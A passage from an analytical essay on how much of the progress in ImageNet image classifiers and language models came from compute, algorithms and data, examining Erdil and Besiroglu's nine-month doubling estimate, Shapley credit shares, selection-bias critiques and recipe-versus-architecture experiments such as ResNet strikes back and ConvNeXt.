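The values of *a* and *b* in this example come from the supplement by Thompson and colleagues, who added the year to the ImageNet regression as a check. The slope for compute stayed at 0.11, so leaving out the date had not distorted it. A likely reason is that later papers included many small networks, such as those for mobile phones, so compute per pass and date were not closely correlated in this sample. They would be closely correlated in a sample of only record-setting networks.

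The same check undermines the idea that compute accounts for nearly all the progress. Adding the year raised the explained variance from 43% to 55%, and Thompson and colleagues calculate that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. That implies efficiency doubled about every 11 months, which falls between Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's of nine, although the 11-month figure refers to compute per pass.

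We can also use the check to split the progress over time. AlexNet's top-1 error was 41% in 2012 and NoisyStudent's was about 11.5% in 2019, a fall of 0.55 on the log₁₀ scale. Seven years at 0.04 a year account for 0.28 of that, so even in the data behind the best-known paper on compute, about half of the improvement came from something other than compute per pass. Some of this half is probably due to larger training sets, which also grew with time and aren't in the regression. Erdil and Besiroglu's model includes compute, data and date together.

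### Algorithms that make extra compute usable

The calculations so far have treated compute and algorithms as separate contributions that add up, but a better algorithm can make more compute worth buying. Residual connections did this for very deep networks. According to OpenAI's account of the growth in compute, spreading a training run over more chips brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016, which limited how large a run could usefully be. In 2016 and 2017, methods such as training on huge batches of examples, along with faster chips and connections, raised that limit. Some of the 300,000-fold growth in compute therefore resulted from better algorithms.

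Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls an innovation scale-dependent if it helps little or not at all in small training runs but more in larger ones. The clearest measurements come from language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Switching to the Transformer helped as much as using about 6 times more compute in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times more in runs of 10¹⁷ FLOP.

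With numbers like these, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms, because the split depends on which change comes first. Suppose a team moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10¹⁷. To do as well with an LSTM, the team would have needed 2,800 times its original compute (100 × 28). If it switches to the Transformer first, the algorithm gets credit for a factor of 6 and the extra compute for about 470. If it adds the compute first, compute gets credit for a factor of 100 and the algorithm for 28.

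### Compute as a source of algorithms

Defenders of compute can reply that the better algorithms also came from compute, because researchers could find them only by running many experiments. Thompson and colleagues suggest that algorithmic improvement may require more computing power. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that language model researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without compute. Besiroglu and colleagues give some quantitative support, estimating from data on computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 that research that uses deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research in general.

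However, several important methods needed little compute. OpenAI estimates that the dropout paper used less than half as much compute as AlexNet, and that the paper introducing Adam, a widely used optimizer, used less than about an eighth as much. The original Transformer used around 16 times as much as AlexNet, but far less than AlphaGo Zero. These estimates cover selected training runs, not everything the researchers tried beforehand, so they don't refute the reply, but they make it less plausible that huge budgets were always necessary.

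The reply is probably partly right, but it supports a different claim, that compute is an input to research because experiments can lead to better algorithms. It doesn't show that training the same kind of network with more compute would have produced the gains. For example, a lab that spent its whole budget on training an enormous AlexNet would not have discovered residual connections that way.

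### The claim in 2026

For language models, the best recent evidence for the importance of compute comes from Mertens and colleagues, who controlled for release date and developer. They compared Llama 2 70B, the top model early in their sample, with GPT-4.5, the top model at the end, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and compute grew about 5,000-fold. They estimate that the extra compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole increase, and that shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Below the frontier, however, they found that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

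Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reached a different conclusion about recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, though the largest may have used more. Defenders of the compute explanation can still reply that Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

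The two accounts differ partly because they cover different models. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they included the few they had, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. A comparison by Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), shows why excluding these models matters. GPT-4.5 did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from later training by reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so the gain isn't purely algorithmic.

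Outside estimates of how much compute models used add further uncertainty. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for large proprietary models, but compute remained dominant when they left those models out.

Both accounts concern language models. The image classifiers of 2012 to 2022 learned from labeled or captioned photographs and had no reinforcement learning stage, so neither the 80–90% share for compute nor Kaplan's conclusion about algorithms can be applied to ImageNet.

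## Fitting a model of compute, data and time to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu put compute, data and publication date into a single formula and fitted it to published ImageNet results. Hernandez and Brown had kept the training images fixed, and Thompson and colleagues had left both images and date out of their main regression. By including all three, Erdil and Besiroglu could estimate each one's share of the gain in accuracy. They ran no experiment, so the accuracy of these estimates depends on the formula and the sample.

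### The sample

The sample contains 124 networks and builds on the one Thompson and colleagues collected. For each network, Erdil and Besiroglu recorded the top-1 accuracy, the date, the number of training images and the training compute. Most papers don't report compute, so they estimated it by counting operations or from the hardware and the training time. When they had to guess how fast the chips ran, they often assumed 30% of peak speed. They used at most three of the best networks from any one paper.

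They left out reruns of older networks, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and because a rerun may benefit from later software. They also left out networks designed by automated architecture search, which they expected to respond differently to extra compute. This excludes designs like EfficientNet-B0, the source of Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure, so the two studies measure progress on partly different networks.

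Each network therefore appears at the size and with the settings its inventors chose. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this an advantage, because a small rerun would miss the strengths that some architectures show only with plenty of compute or data. But compute, data and method all changed from one network to the next, and only the formula can separate their effects.

### The formula

The formula treats accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for compute and one for data:

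accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × years + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × years + 0.063 × ln(images)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Time is measured in years since 2012, and compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. Both logarithms are therefore zero for AlexNet, and its predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%.

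In this formula, a shortage of either compute or images limits accuracy, however much there is of the other. The formula predicts that in 2012 a network with AlexNet's compute and unlimited images would have reached 71% accuracy, while one with AlexNet's images and unlimited compute would have reached 86%. By this estimate, a shortage of compute held AlexNet back more than a shortage of images did, though no network in the sample comes near either extreme.

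At high accuracy the formula behaves like the scaling laws described earlier, with one term for compute and one for data:

error ≈ 0.41 × 0.85^years / compute^0.154 + 0.17 × 0.98^years / images^0.063

Each year of better methods cuts the compute term by about 15% and the data term by about 2%. Ten times as much compute cuts the compute term by 30%, and ten times as many images cut the data term by about 14%. The approximation is poor at AlexNet's accuracy, where it gives an error of 58% instead of 39%, so Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the full logistic version.

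| Effect | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| Year, through compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| Images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |
| Year, through data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |

The last interval includes zero, so the fit does not clearly show that newer methods made better use of a given number of images. The paper labels the intervals 95% in its table but 90% in its text.

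The formula fits the published results closely. At an accuracy of 75%, its predictions are typically off by about two percentage points. But a formula can predict accuracy well and still be wrong about how much each factor contributed, because newer models also tend to use more compute.

### The nine-month doubling time

The doubling time comes from comparing the two coefficients in C. A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The time in which better methods are worth one doubling of compute is therefore

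0.154 × ln 2 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu published a doubling time of 8.95 months, which they calculated by bootstrapping. They drew 100 random samples from their list of networks, allowing repeats, fitted the formula to each sample, and averaged the doubling times. The year coefficient is in the denominator of the doubling time, so a sample with a weak time trend gives a very long doubling time, which can pull the average above the 8 months that the main estimates imply.

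The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, so algorithmic efficiency might have grown by a factor of between 1.4 and 10 a year. Over eight years, the slow end gives a 14-fold gain and the fast end a gain of more than 100 million-fold. The fast end is not believable, because it would mean that by 2020 someone could have trained a network to AlexNet's accuracy with little more compute than AlexNet uses to label two photographs.

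Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well within the interval, as Epoch AI notes in its summary of the study, so the two studies don't conflict. Moore's law's two-year doubling time is also just inside it. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate supports their claim that algorithms improved more than twice as fast as Moore's law, but their data don't rule out equal rates.

The paper also states the central estimate as 101% annual growth in effective compute. This rate is continuously compounded, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 each year. Reading it as an ordinary 101% increase would wrongly imply a doubling time of about 12 months.

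People now use the nine-month figure well beyond image classification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it, along with the 16-month figure, as evidence that algorithms have been a key driver of AI progress in general. Epoch AI converts it to a factor of 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year and uses that as the baseline rate of algorithmic progress in its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*.

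### Better use of compute or better use of data

Because C and D both depend on the date, the fit separates compute-augmenting progress, which acts like more compute, from data-augmenting progress, which acts like more training images. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods expanded effective compute by 101% a year and effective data by 38% a year, both compounded. They conclude that most algorithmic progress was compute-augmenting.

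This need not contradict Hernandez and Brown, who credited much of EfficientNet-B0's gain to "data efficiency," by which they meant training for fewer epochs. Erdil and Besiroglu measure data by the number of images in the training set, however many times a network goes through them, so they count a saving in epochs as compute-augmenting.

Even so, the evidence for the split is weak. The intervals overlap widely, running from 25% to 215% a year for compute-augmenting progress and from −47% to 134% for data-augmenting progress. The effect of the number of training images is also hard to estimate because most networks in the early years used the same 1.28 million.

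The split also depends on the shape of the formula. Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether technology has made labor or machinery more productive. To answer, they need to know how easily one input replaces the other, and a 1978 proof shows that they can't work this out from records of output, inputs and their returns over time. Erdil and Besiroglu have data on individual networks, which is better than a single national total per year. But they chose in advance how compute and data combine, and a different choice could give a different split.

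### Dividing the credit between two networks

The formula is nonlinear, so each factor's share of the progress depends on the order in which the factors are added and can't be read from the coefficients alone. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

For example, a 2016 network might use ten times AlexNet's compute and the same training images. Four years of better methods add 0.636 to C and 0.076 to D, and the extra compute adds 0.355 to C. Predicted accuracy rises from 60.7% to 75.1%, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. The better methods and the extra compute can be added in either order.

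| Order | Points from algorithms | Points from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Compute first | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9.5 | 4.9 |

Algorithms get 72% or 60% of the credit, depending on the order in which algorithms and compute are changed. The Shapley value averages the two orders, weighting them equally by convention, which gives algorithms 66% and compute 34%. When compute, data and algorithms all change, there are six orders to average.

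The same method gives the published shares. The table shows some of them and also splits the algorithmic share into its compute-augmenting and data-augmenting parts. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Pair of networks | Algorithms | Compute-augmenting part | Data-augmenting part | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 60% | 5% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 65% | 6% | 29% | – |
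| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 36% | 5% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 38% | 5% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 29% | 6% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 21% | 4% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These shares are close to those in the row from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, which covers most of the decade. Comparing other pairs of models gives a different share for algorithms, such as 71% or 25%.

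The paper also lists how far the error fell for each pair, and two of those entries must be wrong. It gives a fall of 24.8 points from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 and 10.9 points from ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14. That leaves 13.9 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the table lists 23.7. The entry for AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 has the same problem. The mistakes probably don't affect the shares, which come from the formula's predictions.

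The shares describe predicted gains, which the formula calculates only from a network's date, compute and training images. Any network that matched ResNet-50 on all three would get the same 65% share, whatever its design, so the figure does not measure the effect of residual connections.

### Why the algorithmic share falls over time

Algorithms account for most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 but only a quarter of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate every year, so the smaller share is not evidence that researchers were running out of ideas.

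The algorithmic share falls because the other inputs grew faster. A year of better methods has the same effect as a 2.8-fold increase in compute, so compute-augmenting progress adds more to C than compute does only if compute grows by less than that each year. In the example above, giving the 2016 network 1,000 times AlexNet's compute instead of ten times, with the same methods, would cut the algorithmic share from 66% to 40%.

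More data also accounts for part of the gains in the later pairs. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 used the same images as AlexNet, so more data can't have contributed to their gains. BiT-L and ViT-H/14 used far larger collections, and in the fit, data accounts for about a quarter of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute budgets grew fast enough to reduce the need for methods that save compute. That may be true, but the falling share would look the same if researchers had needed those methods as much as ever. The shares divide up a past gain and are weak evidence of what would have happened if either input had stopped growing.

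### How well the data determine the answer

The published shares have no intervals, although the coefficients behind them are very uncertain. In the example with ten times the compute, changing only the year coefficient to the low or high end of its interval (0.028 or 0.212) moves the algorithmic share from 66% to 30% or 72%. The other coefficients would shift as well, so this range isn't a proper confidence interval, but it shows that "about half" is a rough estimate.

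Erdil and Besiroglu tested whether the shares depend on the accuracy scale by repeating the calculation with log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which stretches the scale near 100%. The shares barely changed. For AlexNet to ViT-H/14, the algorithmic share went from 43.7% to 43.0%. The test used the same fitted formula, so it doesn't check the coefficients.

The coefficients are uncertain partly because the likelihood has several peaks, meaning that very different sets of coefficients fit the data about equally well. Depending on the version of the formula, 2–5% of the resampled datasets led to a peak other than the main one. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against relying on ordinary standard errors and recommend the bootstrap. But with only 100 resamples, the two or three most extreme results on each side determine where a 95% interval ends.

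To stabilize the fit, Erdil and Besiroglu added priors, which pull each coefficient toward zero unless the published results support a larger value. Without them, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of training data. They chose the strength of the priors by testing how well the formula predicted networks left out of the fit. A prior has the most influence on the coefficient that the results constrain least, which here is the effect of training data. The small share of progress attributed to data, and the near-absence of data-augmenting progress, may partly reflect this pull toward zero.

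The constant yearly rate is another simplification. Hernandez and Brown's efficiency records came in jumps. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year, but they had too few networks, most of them from the later years. They say that their results don't show that the pace was constant. The nine-month figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether progress was faster in 2014 or in 2020.

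### The same method applied to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They replaced accuracy with a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and replaced compute with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

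The first version of the study gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months for their preferred formula and 7.5 months for all the formulas together. The abstract gives about 8 months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. The first version attributed 60–95% of the gains to scale and 5–40% to algorithms, a smaller algorithmic share than in image classification.

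The similarity to the nine months for images gives only limited support to either estimate, because the two studies share authors and the same basic design, and a flaw in that design would affect both. Ho and colleagues also extrapolate their trend to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, but they acknowledge that no comparison in their data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

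### When the date stands in for better algorithms

Both studies use the publication date instead of measuring the quality of algorithms, which amounts to assuming that everyone who publishes on the same day has equally good methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the language model study's authors, calls this assumption "clearly false," since some labs have better algorithms and data than others.

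The error matters more if it isn't random, and Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that it probably isn't, because labs know how good their methods are when they decide how large a model to train. If labs with better methods also use more compute or data, the coefficient for scale includes part of the benefit of their methods, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If labs use less compute or data because their methods are better, progress looks faster than it was.

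To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the dataset sizes and dates from the language model study and simulated results with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (−0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

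Whitfill also compares the language model study by Ho and colleagues with experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. The exponent for data was about 0.37 in the experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the year coefficient divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would overstate progress ninefold. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The Epoch AI essay calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" but still concludes that the compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold each year, because different approaches and individual comparisons support this.

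Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate from published results, including the one for ImageNet, where the bias could go in either direction. Designers of networks for mobile phones combined clever methods with little compute, which would make algorithmic progress look too fast. Teams that set accuracy records often combined new methods with a great deal of compute, which would make algorithmic progress look too slow.

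The nine-month figure is sensitive to this kind of error. If the true compute coefficient were 0.31 instead of 0.154, and the year coefficient stayed the same, the doubling time would be 16 months. It would probably be even longer, because compute and date rise together, so a higher estimate of the compute coefficient usually means a lower estimate of the year coefficient.

### Gains that depend on scale

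Year and compute enter the formula separately, so a year of better methods saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. This assumption does not always hold, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that it could be wrong, because newer vision architectures might need more compute than older ones to reach the same accuracy.

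Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much this could matter for language models. Extrapolating from small experiments to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, compared with the 22,000-fold gain from the time trend. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of their total came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scales. In small training runs, all the improvements together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

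The apparently steady invention may therefore be the growing benefit of a few inventions as compute increases. Using figures from an earlier version of that study, Forethought calculates a doubling time of about 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, but about 13 months if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, an efficient variant. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of a standard Transformer.

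These results are extrapolated from experiments that all used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to budgets above 10²². Published results may also fail to settle whether better methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the one they chose, so a good fit isn't enough to answer the question.

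### What else improves with time

A time trend includes the effects of everything that improved along with the algorithms. For language models, better training data may account for the largest part of the trend. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Replacing the oldest collection with the newest raised efficiency 12-fold, and replacing the oldest design with the newest raised it 3.7-fold. Ho and colleagues' formula counts the amount of text but not its quality, so it would attribute much of the gain from newer text to algorithmic progress.

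Patel and Han's experiments were small, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models. The problem is also smaller for image classification before about 2017, because most networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the data could hardly have improved. It is more serious for later networks such as BiT-L and ViT-H/14, which used other collections that the formula describes only by their number of images.

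Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid confusing the effects of date and method. Researchers could look for cases in which a lab's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms, such as an outside limit on its hardware. Or they could run experiments that set the compute and the algorithm directly. Experiments are more practical for ImageNet than for the largest language models, because AlexNet and its early successors are now cheap to train.

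## Old architectures trained with new methods

Erdil and Besiroglu's algorithmic share combines new architectures with better ways of training old ones. Researchers can separate the two in experiments by training an old architecture with new methods, or by changing the architecture and keeping the training the same.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and measurement noise. The recipe includes the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the number of epochs, the random changes made to training images, and regularization, which discourages the network from memorizing its training data. New architectures usually came with new recipes. Their inventors often compared them with published scores for older networks trained in older ways, which made gains from the recipe look like gains from the architecture.

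### ResNets with a modern recipe

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started from ResNet-200, a much deeper version of ResNet-50, and added improvements one at a time. The last two changed the architecture, and the others changed the training recipe.

| Change added | Top-1 accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (90 epochs, stepwise schedule) | 79.0% | – |
| Smoother learning rate schedule | 79.3% | +0.3 |
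| 350 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (aiming for slightly less than full certainty) | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers) | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| RandAugment (randomly distorting the images) | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Less weight decay (a pull on the parameters toward zero) | 82.2% | +1.5 |
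| Squeeze-and-Excitation (reweighting the network's channels) | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D (small changes to the layers that shrink the image) | 83.4% | +0.5 |

The new training recipe added 3.2 points and the architecture changes added 1.2, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the recipe. Training compute rose about fourfold, almost entirely because of the extra epochs.

The individual rows are less reliable than the total, because each row's gain depends on the changes made before it. Longer training lowered accuracy at first because the network overfitted its training images, and it helped only after regularization was added. Dropout also appeared to hurt accuracy until Bello and colleagues reduced the weight decay. In a separate test on ResNet-200, reducing the weight decay lowered accuracy by 0.8 points without other regularization but raised it by 0.2 points with other regularization.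 The 1.5-point gain in the table therefore depends on the other regularization used.

Wightman and colleagues left ResNet-50 unchanged and looked for the best recipe for each of three training lengths. The last column is calculated from the number of epochs and the image size.

| Recipe | Epochs | Training image size | Top-1 accuracy | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard recipe | 90 | 224 × 224 | 76.1% | 1 |
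| A3 | 100 | 160 × 160 | 78.1% | 0.6 |
| A2 | 300 | 224 × 224 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| A1 | 600 | 224 × 224 | 80.4% | 6.7 |

A3 is the best evidence that recipes improved, because it gains 2.0 points with the same architecture and about 40% less compute. Part of the gain, about 0.4 points in one run, comes from cropping the test images less tightly, which doesn't affect training.

Wightman and colleagues also repeated the A2 recipe with 100 different random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The steps of 0.2 or 0.3 points in the first table are averages of only two runs, so some of them may be partly luck.

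### Longer training is also more compute

Researchers usually treat the number of epochs as part of the recipe, so the effect of extra compute can be mistaken for that of a better method. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) helps separate the two by reporting results for the same networks after 100, 200 and 400 epochs. ResNet-50 reached 77.5%, 78.8% and 79.3%. The 100-epoch score is 1.4 points above PyTorch's standard result at about the same compute, and quadrupling the compute added another 1.8 points. More than half of the improvement therefore needed longer training. Wightman and colleagues found a similar split. Accuracy rose 2.0 points from the standard recipe to A3, and another 2.3 from A3 to A1, which uses about 12 times as much compute.

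The extra compute doesn't account for all of those later points, since longer training made ResNet-200 worse until regularization improved. But Erdil and Besiroglu count every epoch as compute, while Bello and colleagues' three-quarters share for the recipe includes the benefit of nearly four times as many epochs. So that share can't be applied directly to the algorithmic part of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate.

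Training length can change which architecture looks better. After 100 epochs, ResNet-50 was 0.8 points ahead of a Vision Transformer that uses about as many operations per image. After 400 epochs, the Vision Transformer was 1.1 points ahead.

Even when training length is fixed, the ranking of two networks can depend on the training recipe. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 was more accurate when both networks used its recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate when both used its recipe (80.4% to 79.2%). Comparing each network under its own best recipe is therefore fairer than giving both the same one, and it puts DeiT-S half a point ahead.

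EfficientNet-B0, the source of the 44-fold efficiency gain, was trained with a modern recipe from the start. Its published accuracy is 77.1%, one point above the standard ResNet-50. When both models use the A1 recipe, EfficientNet-B0 reaches 77.0% and ResNet-50 reaches 80.4%, so its original lead in accuracy came from the recipe. EfficientNet-B0 uses a tenth as many operations per image as ResNet-50, and that saving comes from its architecture.

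### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture much more thoroughly in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They first trained ResNet-50 with a modern 300-epoch recipe. Then, keeping the recipe fixed, they rebuilt the network step by step to resemble Swin, a Vision Transformer that processes an image in local windows. They did not add attention, the central mechanism Transformers use to relate distant parts of their input. They called the result ConvNeXt and repeated the process starting from ResNet-200.

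| Step | From ResNet-50 | Billion operations per image | From ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network and recipe | 76.1% | 4.1 | 78.2% |
| Modern recipe | 78.8% | 4.1 | 81.1% |
| Different distribution of layers | 79.4% | 4.5 | 81.3% |
| Cutting the image into patches at the start | 79.5% | 4.4 | 81.6% |
| Depthwise convolution (each filter sees one channel) | 78.3% | 2.4 | 80.5% |
| Wider layers | 80.5% | 5.3 | 81.9% |
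| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% | 4.6 | 82.6% |
| Moving the depthwise filter to the start of the block | 79.9% | 4.1 | 82.0% |
| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% | 4.2 | 82.3% |
| Smoother activation function | 80.6% | 4.2 | 82.2% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% | 4.2 | 82.7% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% | 4.2 | 83.2% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5% | 4.5 | 83.4% |
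| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% | 4.5 | 83.6% |

For the smaller network, the training recipe added 2.7 points and the architecture 3.2, while training compute rose about 3.7-fold. For the larger one, the recipe added 2.9 points and the architecture 2.5, while compute rose about 3.4-fold. Architecture therefore accounts for about half of the gain, compared with a quarter in Bello and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because Bello and colleagues made only two modest changes to the architecture, while Liu and colleagues changed nearly every part of it. None of the components Liu and colleagues used was new. For example, MobileNet and Xception had already popularized depthwise convolution.

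Several steps make sense only in pairs. Depthwise convolution lowers accuracy by 1.2 points because it nearly halves the computation, but this leaves room for wider layers, which add 2.2 points. Moving the filter lowers accuracy by 0.7 points but reduces the computation that larger filters need, and enlarging the filters then restores the lost accuracy. Together, these two steps save a tenth of the operations. Layer normalization slightly improves the rebuilt network, although earlier research had found that it made the original ResNet worse.

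### The 1989 digit network

A much smaller experiment changed data as well as methods. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network has fewer than 10,000 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from a later collection of digits. His network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, fairly close to the original's 102.

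Karpathy then updated the training. A modern loss function raised the number of mistakes slightly, to 87, and a modern optimizer cut it to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel reduced it to 43, and dropout combined with a simpler activation function reduced it to 32. Error fell by about 60% with no extra data, though training took nearly four times as long. Karpathy found that longer training and the new activation function made little difference by themselves.

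He also tried both sets of methods on about 50,000 images.

| Test error | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 images | 4.09% | 1.59% |
| 50,000 images | 2.74% | 1.25% |

Results for all four combinations are enough to divide the credit without fitting a formula. If the methods change first, they account for 2.50 points of the 2.84-point fall, or 88%. If the data change first, the methods account for 1.49 points, or 52%. The Shapley value for methods is the average of the two, 70%.

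These shares are rough. The run with 1989 methods and more data processed about 30 times as many examples as the original, so its gain combines data and compute. With modern methods, the extra data corrected only eight more digits. Karpathy was also watching the test score as he chose his changes.

### Convolutions against Vision Transformers at large scale

By the early 2020s, many researchers believed that Vision Transformers made better use of very large datasets than convolutional networks. Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), using NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021. They trained versions of different sizes on a Google collection of about 4 billion labeled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips. They then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet. They tuned simple settings such as the learning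 rate but left the design and the main training procedure unchanged.

The best NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8%. The largest new NFNet reached 90.3%, and a change to the fine-tuning recipe raised that to 90.4% without using more compute. Nearly all of the 3.6-point gain therefore came from more data, more compute and a bigger network of the same type.

Vision Transformers had reached similar accuracy with similar compute. Smith and colleagues estimate that one with 90.2% accuracy would take 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, one with 90.3% 130,000, and one with 90.45% 280,000. The comparison depends on the hardware, since NFNets are optimized for TPU v4. On the older TPU v3, the largest NFNet would need about 250,000 core-hours (printed in the paper as "250", evidently without the thousands), while the Vision Transformer with 90.2% accuracy needed 210,000.

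Architecture matters more in other comparisons. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, found that the model needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets for the same performance. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of convolution and attention that almost matched an earlier NFNet with half the training time. These savings are small compared with the 275-fold range of compute budgets that Smith and colleagues tested.

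Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for a "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that is expressive enough and trains stably. Much of the architectural progress after AlexNet, including residual connections, helped models meet those two conditions. Their experiment is good evidence that replacing convolution with attention contributed little to accuracy at the top of the ImageNet rankings, but it doesn't show that architecture as a whole has contributed little since 2012.

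### Speed records on small images

More recent experiments on training recipes mostly use small images, because these experiments need little compute to repeat. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 such images in ten categories, and competitors try to train a network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) compares its record with 6.3 seconds for a 2023 method and about 10.4 for a 2019 method, all on the same type of chip. Training became about three times faster in five years, so speed doubled roughly every three years. This progress is slower than either ImageNet estimate, but these figures measure time rather than operations, and the 2019 method was already built for speed.

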